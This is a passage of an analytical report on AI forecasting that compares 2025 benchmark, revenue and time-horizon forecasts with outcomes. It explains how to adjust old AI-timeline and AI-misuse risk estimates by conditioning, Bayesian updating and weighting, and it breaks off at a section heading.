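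The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the combined forecast as about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. The benchmark forecasts were closest for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Scores exceeded the median forecast by 20 points on Cybench and by nearly 13 points on OSWorld, where Epoch had corrected an earlier result of 66.3%. The RE-Bench match is uncertain because the final score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have done better.

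Across all seven questions, 702 of 906 intervals contained the result, or about 77%. That is close to the intended 80%, but there were only seven outcomes, and the same unexpected result affected every revenue forecast. The revenue intervals did worst, and the survey form had also given those respondents the same outdated starting point of $4.7 billion. That figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch later put the December total at about $6.4 billion.

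The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure on the form. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, well short of $30.4 billion. By this calculation, the four-month-old baseline made the forecast too low by a factor of about 1.36, and forecasters underestimated growth by a further factor of 1.4. This split assumes that they multiplied the number they were given, as many of their written explanations suggest. Epoch attributes more of the error to growth, since revenue rose about 4.8-fold in a year, but the baseline's contribution is sizable either way.

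OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so forecasts made before and after the announcement can be compared on the same question. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. By the AI Futures Project's count, 138 people forecast before the announcement and 275 after it. Epoch reports that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. Different people answered at the two times, so the announcement may not explain all of the change. Someone using only the pooled median of 40% would not know that it combined two quite different forecasts.

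The later forecasters may have overshot partly because the 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, while Epoch's evaluations determined the final result. Epoch's highest score for o3 was only 18.7%, so a forecaster who started from 24% started too high.

Some questions become harder to score because the measures they rely on change. Respondents gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high, but OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025, so the forecast has no result. The maintainers of the OSWorld benchmark changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so a score from December is not fully comparable with the one respondents saw when they answered.

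### LEAP forecasts that newer models overtook

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP panelists answered questions about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems that its makers keep adding to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the median forecast for 2030 about five years early. The institute says the 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, whatever later models score on newer problems.

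The jump was smaller than the percentages make it seem. A reader commenting on the institute's post noted that the hard set had only 15 problems. The leading models had each solved one before GPT-5.2 solved five, and the median forecast of 14% is about two problems. If the 15 problems are a random sample of similar ones, a score of five is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. But forecasters were predicting the best score, and the best of many noisy scores tends to rise even when the underlying ability does not. They should have allowed for that, so the small sample only partly excuses their underestimate.

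The institute reports spring median forecasts for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR's 8 May result for Mythos Preview, 3 hours 6 minutes, passed the public's median but not the other two. The experts' median will be right only if the longest measured horizon, which had just doubled, grows by just another 10% in the almost eight months after that result.

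The experts' median implies that time horizons double about every seven months, which matches the long-run trend from 2019 to 2025. More recent growth was faster. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 for the 50% horizon. METR finds similar trends at both success rates, and at 89 days per doubling, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would grow to about 11 hours by the end of December. Continuing the older, slower trend would give the experts' median, although the experts may have reached it in other ways.

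In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report much longer horizons, of up to 27 hours for public models at METR in November, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. These horizons are for 50% success on a new, harder set of tasks, so they don't directly settle a forecast about 80% success. If the 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months from 8 May, it passed 3.4 hours before the end of May and reached about 11 hours by 20 November. Eleven hours would also exceed the eight hours that the median superforecaster expected in 2028 and the median expert expected in 2030.

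### How much a missed median proves

A well-calibrated forecaster's medians should be too low about half the time, so a result above the median does not by itself show a mistake. The full distribution shows how surprised the forecaster should have been. In LEAP's programming question, the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. A score of 33% in the first weeks is much stronger evidence against the panelists near the median, whose forecasts were much lower, than against that top quarter.

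A forecast can also look worse early on than it does later. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. The record was then about five hours. By 5 March, seven weeks later, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the January forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative".

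METR's November figure of 27 hours is only slightly above Cotra's median. Another six weeks of growth at the reported rate would bring it to about 35 hours, still within the forecast range, so Cotra may have abandoned a reasonable forecast too soon. This is uncertain because METR used new tasks, and the same models might have scored higher on the old ones. If the old tasks would have given twice as many hours, the result would be well outside the range. METR could not easily check this with the old tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that they give unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

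METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, then finding the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% or 80% success rate. With few long tasks, small changes in the results can change that length a lot. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gave a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than Cotra's whole forecast range. The January revision raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

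Human completion times are another source of uncertainty. In the reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous forum author ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. That equals a little over four months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Past measurements are therefore better evidence of whether forecasters got the rate right than of whether they got a particular level right.

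The published record also omits some leading models. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A forecast of the longest published horizon can come true because an evaluator has not yet tested a better model, and the same number will then be too low as an estimate of what AI can do.

### From benchmark scores to milestone dates

All of these results arrived within about three years of the forecasts, while many HLMI forecasts look decades ahead. The institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. Those estimates concerned existential risk, not milestone dates, so the finding doesn't rule out a link between benchmark accuracy and accurate timelines, but it does mean that a user can't assume one.

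In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 had an average accuracy score of −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059. Higher is better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. Respondents with earlier timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark results, but Epoch found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the two groups (p = 0.39).

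The AI Futures Project suggests that, since the benchmark forecasts were about right and the median respondent expected HLMI in 2030, the world would "naively" seem on track for HLMI that year. But respondents who gave later dates predicted the benchmarks at least as well, so the same reasoning would support their dates too. Forecasters can agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't settle whose timeline is right. Epoch contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades and sees benchmarks as a weaker guide to real-world usefulness.

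When a model combines many estimates, the direction of the errors matters more than their size. Suppose a model adds seven durations of six months each, and each is wrong by 1.8 months. If all seven are too long, the forecast date is 12.6 months too late. If each is equally likely to be too long or too short, independently of the others, the errors partly cancel and the typical error in the total is about 4.8 months. Asking more experts reduces the scatter in each estimate but doesn't correct a mistake they all share. In the tournament, whole groups gave low AI probabilities, and two of the tournament inputs in Hadshar's version of the Direct Approach, spending and algorithmic progress, both made its forecast date later.

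Even if forecasters consistently err in one direction on one kind of input, their final date can be wrong in either direction. A forecaster may underestimate both how fast benchmark scores will rise and how far a high score is from the milestone. The first mistake makes the date too late and the second makes it too early, so correcting only the first could make the forecast worse. In the *AI 2027* model, RE-Bench scores can now be used to test the path to saturation. The best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, below the 1.5 that Lifland and Jurkovic treated as saturation. These scores do not test the seven gaps after saturation.

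The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The question will be one of the first tests of how well these groups forecast a broad milestone, and their answers will be more than seven years old.

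## Adjusting an old estimate without asking again

Forecasters often need to use an old estimate long before its accuracy can be checked, and they can't always ask the same experts again. They can still use arithmetic to bring it closer to the present by converting it to calendar years, ruling out the years that have passed without the milestone, updating it on later evidence, and combining it with estimates made at other times. The first AI Impacts survey, from 2016, is a good test case because its answers are more than ten years old and later rounds asked the same question about HLMI.

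### Converting to calendar years

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, give the combined 2016 forecast as a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. Respondents completed the survey between 3 May and 28 June 2016, so both numbers count from the middle of that year:

calendar year = year of the answer + years stated

This gives 2025 for the 10% chance and 2061 for the 50% chance, the same years Grace and colleagues list for 2016 in their report on the 2023 survey. But the preprint came out in 2017 and the journal version in 2018, so readers who count from publication get 2062 or 2063 for the 50% chance. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) repeats the result as "45 years", which readers could take to mean 2064. The 2017 paper itself gives 2057 for its own respondents in a comparison with another survey, and doesn't explain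 the difference from 2061.

Counting from 2018 instead of 2016 hardly changes a forecast of 45 years, but it moves the 10% date from the past (2025) to the future (2027).

The questions about fixed periods need the same conversion. In 2016 they covered the next 10, 25 and 50 years, which end in 2026, 2041 and 2066. The periods in the 2023 survey end in 2033, 2043 and 2063. As Adamczewski points out, such questions refer to different calendar years in every round, so anyone comparing two rounds must first fit curves to the answers.

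Some surveys state their results in calendar years, which need no conversion. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Readers can still misjudge how old these estimates are, because the experts answered in 2012 and 2013 but one online copy of the paper is dated August 2025. The estimates also refer to an easier milestone, a machine that matches or beats an ordinary worker in most occupations, and converting dates can't correct for that difference.

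### Removing the years that have passed

An expert who gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 put some probability on years that are now over. Write F(t) for the probability the expert gave to arrival by year t. If the milestone has not arrived by year s, the probability that it arrives by t becomes:

P(by t | not by s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

The top of the fraction is the probability the expert gave to the years between s and t, and the bottom is all the probability that remains. For the 2016 survey, with s = 2025 and t = 2061, the fraction is (0.50 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 44%. The chance of HLMI by 2061 falls from 50% to 44% because nine years have passed without it.

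The new median is the year when the old curve reaches 55%, which is the 10 percentage points already past plus half of the remaining 90. The two published points don't determine that year exactly, but a gamma curve drawn through them reaches 55% in about 2067, and a lognormal curve in about 2069. The median therefore moves six to eight years later, although the median wait gets slightly shorter, from 45 years in 2016 to between 42 and 44 in 2025.

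Removing the years that have passed without HLMI can never make a median earlier, yet the people who answered in October 2023 gave a much earlier median, 2047. The dates of the comparison explain little of the difference, since removing only the seven years up to October 2023 still gives a median of about 2066. The main reason is that the formula accounts only for the passing of time. Someone who expected HLMI in 2040 and someone who expected it in 2090 would both have predicted its absence in 2023, so that absence is weak evidence about which of them was right. The abilities of AI systems are stronger evidence, but the formula leaves them out. Grace and colleagues note that the 2023 survey followed an eventful year that included the launches of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first two versions of Claude.

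The two effects pushed the 10% date in opposite directions. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, that date moved two years later, from 2025 to 2027, while the 50% date moved 14 years earlier. The 2016 respondents had put much of their near-term probability on years that then passed without the milestone, but the 2023 respondents thought it was more likely to arrive in the following decades.

Conditioning a group's forecast also requires choosing whether to average the experts' answers before or after conditioning. Suppose two experts' answers average to the same 10% and 50% as the 2016 survey.

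| | By 2025 | By 2061 | By 2061, given no HLMI by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 20% | 90% | 87.5% |
| Expert B | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Average first, then condition | 10% | 50% | 44% |
| Condition first, then average | | | 49% |

Averaging first treats the experts as rival theories. Expert A put 20% on years that passed without HLMI, so A's share of the weight drops from 50% to 44%. Conditioning first keeps the two experts' weights equal. Averaging first suits a user whose own belief was an even mixture of the two views, while conditioning first suits a user who wants to know what the group would now think on average. Most users have only the published average, so they can only condition after averaging. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts released the anonymized answers, so users can do either.

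The formula is least reliable when an expert expected the milestone to have happened long before now. It then divides by the small probability left for later dates, which may depend more on the fitted curve than on the expert's answers. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted gamma curve gives 99.98%. The curve leaves 0.02% for later years, 500 times less than the respondent's 10%. Errors like this had little effect on the survey's combined curve, but they could badly distort a calculation for one person.

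### Davidson's worked example

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, makes the most thorough use of years without success. It estimates what probability of AGI would be reasonable for someone who knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that the effort had not yet produced AGI. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

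Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from past trials. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The 64 years from 1956 to 2020 passed without AGI, so the adjusted record has one success in 66 observations, and the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66. The chance of no AGI in any of the next 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%, leaving about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

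The trouble is in what the rule implies about 1956. It gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. It also depends on how the user divides up time, since trials of two years give 83% for the same decade and trials of one month give 99%. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a chosen first-trial probability, 1/N. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is:

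1 / (N + n/v)

Here v is the number of imaginary successes, which controls how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson prefers N = 300, based on rough comparisons with other ambitious technologies, and considers anything from 100 to 1,000 reasonable. With N = 300 and v = 1, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because the starting estimate already made early success unlikely.

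The earlier conditioning formula gives the same result. When v = 1, the probability of success within n trials is n / (N − 1 + n). This is 17.6% for the 64 years to 2020 and 21.1% for the 80 years to 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036, given no AGI by 2020, is therefore (0.211 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.176), or about 4%. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the same calculation gives a 2.6% chance by 2036.

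Davidson's overall estimate for 2036 is higher, at 8%, because the report counts trials by growth in the total work done by AI researchers and in the computation used to develop AI, as well as by calendar years. When these grow quickly, a few years contain many trials, which raises the chance of success in the coming years and makes past failures more informative. Other inputs that Davidson finds plausible give estimates from 1% to 18%.

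The method would give the same fall from 4% to 2.6% if AI had not improved at all since 2020, because it leaves out evidence about how close AI is to AGI. Davidson lists this as a weakness and presents the result as a starting point that other evidence should change.

### Updating on new evidence

Bayes' rule gives the size of that change. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

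new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the milestone is near, divided by the probability of seeing it if the milestone is not near. Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance that a milestone will arrive by 2030. A new AI result then appears that had a 60% chance of occurring if the milestone arrives by 2030 and a 20% chance if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the old odds of 0.25 (0.20/0.80) by 3 gives new odds of 0.75, which is a probability of about 43% (0.75/1.75).

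Removing past years is a special case of this rule. In the 2016 survey, HLMI had a 50% probability of arriving by 2061, which is odds of 1. If HLMI arrives by 2061, the survey implies an 80% chance that it would not have come by 2025, because 10 of those 50 percentage points fall before then. If it arrives after 2061, it is certain not to have come by 2025. The ratio of these two probabilities is 0.8, so the new odds are 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the probability is again 44%.

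We can also use the rule to estimate how much other evidence it would take to move from the 2016 forecast to the 2023 one. On the gamma curve used above, the 2016 respondents put about 36% on HLMI by 2047, or 31% after removing the years to October 2023. The 2023 respondents put 50% on it. Moving from 31% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of a little over 2, which means that seven years of AI progress need to have been only about twice as likely if HLMI arrives by 2047 as if it doesn't. This comparison assumes that the two groups would have agreed if they had seen the same evidence. If so, fairly modest evidence can move a median by almost 20 years, because the curve is so flat.

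The main danger is counting evidence twice. If the expert who gave 20% had already seen the new result, the 20% includes it. Without the result, the expert's odds would have been 0.25/3, or a probability of about 8%. A user who applies the ratio again gets 43%, when the estimate should still be 20%. If someone else then takes the 43% and repeats the step, the estimate reaches 69% without any new evidence.

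To avoid counting evidence twice, a user needs to know the evidence cutoff. They can safely add evidence that appeared after it. Earlier evidence is harder to handle because the expert may have overlooked it or given it little weight. Using a publication date as the cutoff causes the opposite mistake. Someone who dates the October 2023 answers to their journal publication in October 2025 will leave out two years of results that no respondent had seen.

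A single cutoff date isn't enough when important news arrives while a survey is open, as the o3 announcement did during the AI Digest survey. Updating the pooled median for o3 would count the announcement twice for the two thirds of respondents who answered after it, while not updating would ignore it for the third who answered before. A user who had the date of each answer could update only those given before the announcement.

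The likelihood ratio is also a judgment, and it has to allow for evidence already counted. Two benchmark results that each have a ratio of 3 would together raise 20% to 69% if they were independent. If both come from the same model and the second was predictable from the first, the second adds almost nothing and the estimate stays near 43%. Software can keep such calculations consistent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, partly so that risk estimates can change as information arrives. These networks link many probabilities, so a change in one carries through to the others. Users still have to find out what evidence the experts' estimates already reflect.

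### Combining estimates of different ages

Suppose one expert gave 20% in January and another gave 40% in June, after the result with a likelihood ratio of 3 appeared. A plain average is 30%. Updating the January estimate for that result raises it to 43%, and the average to about 41%. Most of the apparent disagreement came from the dates, so forecasters should update estimates to a common date before averaging them. Often they lack the information to do this and adjust each estimate's weight in the average instead.

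Giving old and new estimates equal weight treats them as equally informative, which is reasonable within a survey that lasts two weeks. Across the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the plain average of the median years (2061, 2060 and 2047) is 2056. But the 2023 respondents could draw on nearly everything the earlier groups knew, plus several more years of results. The earlier surveys also add relatively few answers on HLMI, 259 and 461 compared with 1,714 in 2023. Averaging the three therefore mostly pulls the forecast back toward outdated evidence.

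Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, computes its Community Prediction as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It ranks the forecasts on a question from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the newest ten get about 43% of the weight and the oldest fifty less than 4%. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* calls this a "time-weighted" aggregation, but the weights depend on order, not on elapsed time, so the newest forecast still gets the most weight even if nobody has returned to the question for a year.

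Recency weighting assumes that later forecasters know what earlier ones knew and more. It also treats an old forecast as neglected, although the forecaster may still believe it. Metaculus' *now you can reaffirm your predictions* explains that forecasters can therefore resubmit an unchanged number, which gives it a new date and more weight. The new date is informative if the forecaster reconsidered the question, but forecasters can also resubmit with one click without reconsidering it.

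There is good evidence that recency weighting helps on ordinary forecasting questions. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* tests several methods on 899 questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. Weighting by recency, following Metaculus's procedure, improved the score of a simple average from 0.138 to 0.122, while averaging the log odds without weighting reached only 0.130. Adding forecasters' track records seems to matter less. On questions that resolved in 2021, a more complex Metaculus model that also weighted and calibrated individual users scored 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction. Metaculus retired the more complex model in November 2024. All of these questions had resolved, but no HLMI forecast has, so the size of the benefit may not carry over.

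Always favoring new forecasts can also discard old ones when nothing has happened. In *Kairosis*, Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024) instead estimate when the distribution of forecasts last changed and give the most weight to forecasts made since then. This method might have separated the AI Digest survey's answers from before and after o3, but it needs many more dated forecasts than three survey rounds provide.

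In its 2023 literature review, Epoch AI weighted forecasts of transformative or general AI by trust instead of date. Eight staff members rated how much they trusted each forecast, and Epoch averaged their ratings. The table shows the forecasts based on people's overall judgment. Samotsvety is a team of forecasters with a strong record, and Holden Karnofsky is a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

| Forecast | Probability by 2050 | Epoch's weight |
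|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 40% | 0.08 |
| Metaculus, 11 October 2022 | 63% | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety | 60% | 0.40 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 60% | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 44% | 0.12 |
| **Combined with Epoch's weights** | **57%** | |
| **Combined with equal weights** | **53%** | |

Weighting forecasts by trust relies on the raters to recognize reliable forecasters and to take each forecast's age into account. The forecasts here differed in age. Karnofsky wrote of a chance "within 15 years (by 2036)", which dates his forecast to about 2021. Epoch put it next to a Metaculus figure from October 2022 without adjusting for the difference. The weights changed the result by only four points because the forecasts were fairly close together.

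The method of averaging can matter more. Epoch combined the judgments in the table using the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root, reasoning that each forecaster had already considered all the evidence. An old, extreme estimate strongly affects the result under this method. Combining an outdated 1% with a current 50% gives 9%, while a plain average gives 25.5%. For forecasts from formal models, Epoch used a weighted plain average, treating each weight as the probability that the model's assumptions are right. This gave 27% by 2050. Davidson's model received a weight of 0.28, but individual staff members' weights for it ranged from 0.08 to 0.50.

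Epoch kept the two groups separate, which avoided another form of double counting. Cotra's personal forecast builds on Cotra's own model, which had the largest weight among the models, and Karnofsky drew on several models in the review. Averaging all ten forecasts as if they were independent would count Cotra's model at least twice, once directly and again through the people who relied on it.

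## Estimates tied to a capability instead of a date

Updating an estimate on new evidence requires a likelihood ratio, which someone has to judge after the evidence arrives. Experts can make much the same judgment in advance through conditional elicitation. They estimate how likely an event would be if AI had a stated capability, and a later user checks whether AI has it. The estimate should then go out of date more slowly, because the user can look up AI's current capabilities, which are the part that changes fastest. The gap estimates behind *AI 2027* partly work this way, since they start from the saturation of RE-Bench, whenever that happens. The most complete examples concern risks instead of milestones, and two surveys on biological risk come close to testing the method.

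### A curve from benchmark tasks to risk

SaferAI wanted risk estimates that would stay usable as new AI models came out. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treat the yearly harm from one kind of event as a product of four factors:

risk = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

They divide the probability of success into steps. For each factor, they first estimate a baseline, the value with little or no AI use, and then ask experts how AI would change it.

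To give "better AI" a fixed meaning, the researchers choose a benchmark whose tasks they can rank by difficulty and pick about five, from easy to hard. For each task, the experts assume an AI that succeeds at it more than nine times in ten but usually fails at anything harder. Each expert then gives a best guess for the factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between them. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers as a group and then answer again. Only the second answers count. Joining the estimates for the chosen tasks gives a curve that also covers the capability levels between them.

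The table shows what one expert might say about one step. The numbers are invented.

| Hardest task the AI reliably solves | Probability that the step succeeds |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 20% |
| Task 1 | 22% |
| Task 2 | 26% |
| Task 3 | 35% |
| Task 4 | 50% |
| Task 5 | 60% |

If the best AI this year reaches task 3, the estimate is 35%. If next year's best AI falls halfway between tasks 4 and 5, the forecaster can raise the estimate to 55% without consulting the expert again.

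A Bayesian network then combines the factors, distinguishing steps that must all succeed from those that are alternatives. As in the *AI 2027* model, the total comes from many random draws. Each draw takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert, so a pessimist's answers stay together and the spread of totals reflects both disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty.

### What a new score leaves out of date

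In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. Nine experts gave estimates for one scenario, and AI-simulated experts supplied estimates at scale. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available at the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline, and an AI that solved every benchmark task would raise it much further. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

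It describes its curves as "static, forward-looking mappings". A new benchmark score changes which point on the curve the user reads, but the curve stays where the experts drew it. Suppose defenses improve during the year, so that the step's chance of success with an AI halfway between tasks 4 and 5 falls from 55% to 45%. The benchmark score doesn't change, so the user has no warning that the estimate is now ten percentage points too high. The number of actors and the damage per success can also change unnoticed, and the errors multiply. If all four factors are 20% too high, the total is about twice what it should be (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1).

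The same score can also imply different abilities over time. SaferAI encourages its experts to infer what else an AI could do if it can solve a given task, and an expert answering in 2025 would naturally picture a 2025 system. A later system trained on similar problems might solve the same task with less general ability.

The curve also stops at the hardest task, so once a model solves every task, all stronger models get the same estimate. SaferAI picks only benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum, but scores rise as models improve. On Cybench, one of the two benchmarks it used, the best score had reached 82% by the end of 2025. The experts' answers varied more as the tasks got harder, so the curve is least certain in the range that newer models are entering.

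Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios lean toward familiar kinds of event, partly because they looked only 12 months ahead. They published in December 2025, so those 12 months are now over. A user in December 2026 can enter the latest score in minutes but still relies on 2025 judgments about everything else.

### A condition that came true early

From December 2024 to February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute polled 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the median expert's answers:

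| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

Most experts expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. According to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute then ran the test with the biosecurity group SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025.

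A reader in July 2025 had to choose between 0.3% and 1.5%. For a single consistent expert, the two are related by

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

where p is the chance the expert gave to the condition being met and r is the risk if it isn't. Since r can't be negative, p can be at most 20%. With p at 5%, r is about 0.24%. The 0.3% therefore gave the capability little weight because the experts thought it was years away. Once o3 had it, that reason was gone, and the reader should have started from 1.5%.

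*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute memo on the study, gives the condition as AI achieving the result "in the first quarter of 2026". An expert who expected the result after 2030 had to imagine AI at least four years ahead of that forecast, and probably more advanced in other respects too. The o3 result might mean that AI was that far ahead, or that the test was easier for AI than the experts had assumed. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* gives some support to the second explanation, because it reports that AI had begun to surpass individual experts on the test about a year earlier, before the survey started. A reader who thought the two explanations equally likely, and kept 0.3% for the second, would have arrived at 0.9%. The equal weights are a guess, but 0.9% is easier to defend than either published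 figure alone.

The experts' answers also don't seem to depend much on which capability the condition describes. Enabling half of non-experts to make a virus is far more dangerous than a high score on a test, but its median was slightly lower, at 1.25% compared with 1.5%. That difference may be noise, but the order still suggests that many respondents were reacting to "AI is much better at biology" in general. For the same reason, a reader could not apply another fivefold increase after learning that AI had probably met a second of the study's conditions, as the institute reported. Each answer already reflects a world in which the other capabilities are more likely.

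Safeguards also matter, because they removed most of the added risk in the influenza scenario. The reader would have had to find out which safeguards were in place and how much the experts had already accounted for them.

TIME's *In the Loop* (28 July 2025) said that human-caused pandemics could now be "five times more likely than they were just a year ago". The study doesn't support this comparison, because it gave no estimate for 2024 or 2025. Both of its figures are for 2028, and they differ in what they assume about AI.

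### Before and after a laboratory trial

The institute could use a trial from the summer of 2025 to check whether estimates move as conditional answers imply. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time. Participants had eight weeks to complete three core tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

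The trial had too few successes to measure the effect precisely. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by three quarters. The AI group got further through most of the intermediate steps. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, estimates in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the likely effect for an average novice is between 0.69 and 2.4 times.

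Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that, before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them and to estimate the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results. The institute also asked what they would think if a 2026 repeat of the trial, with newer AI, had various outcomes.

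| | Success rate with AI | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the results | 27% (median forecast) | 0.3% |
| After the results | 5.2% (actual) | 0.2% |
| If a 2026 repeat finds | 5% | 0.3% |
| If a 2026 repeat finds | 25% | 0.7% |
| If a 2026 repeat finds | 50% | 1.3% |

In the hypothetical answers, lowering the success rate from 25% to 5% reduces the risk from 0.7% to 0.3%, a fall of more than half. When respondents, who had expected a rate of 27%, learned that it was actually 5.2%, their median risk estimate fell by a third, from 0.3% to 0.2%. This was the direction the hypothetical answers implied, but the change was 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.4.

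The starting estimate is also lower than the last three rows imply. Based on those rows, people who expected a success rate of 27% should have started near 0.7%. They started at 0.3%, which is the risk given there for a rate of 5%. Respondents may have made their overall estimate without thinking much about the trial, then given the trial more weight when a question mentioned it.

This comparison is rough. The hypothetical trial is a later one with better AI, and Parry and colleagues don't say in their text whether those medians come from the first survey or the second. If they come from the second, respondents already knew the 2025 result and may have based their answers on their new estimates. Respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by the second survey, so the trial may not account for the whole change. The starting median is also uncertain at this scale, because the text gives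 0.3% for all 77 respondents, but according to a footnote, a chart shows 0.2% for the same group.

The individual changes are stronger evidence that estimates tended to fall. Of the 65 people who answered twice, 26 lowered their risk estimate and nine raised it. If rises and falls had been equally likely among those 35, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The other 30 did not change their estimate, although the result had surprised most respondents.

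The first of these surveys also bears on the earlier 1.5%. The institute heard about the trial in August 2025, after it had reported that o3 matched the virologists, so respondents gave their 0.3% when the earlier study's condition was already true. If the 1.5% had been a good prediction of experts' later views, the new median should have been much closer to it. The new question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the estimates if anything. Expert opinion probably hardly moved when the condition came true, although different people answered and some may not have known about o3. The 1.5% could still be the better estimate of the risk, because the experts may have been right the first time and slow to react later.

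### Supposing something and learning it

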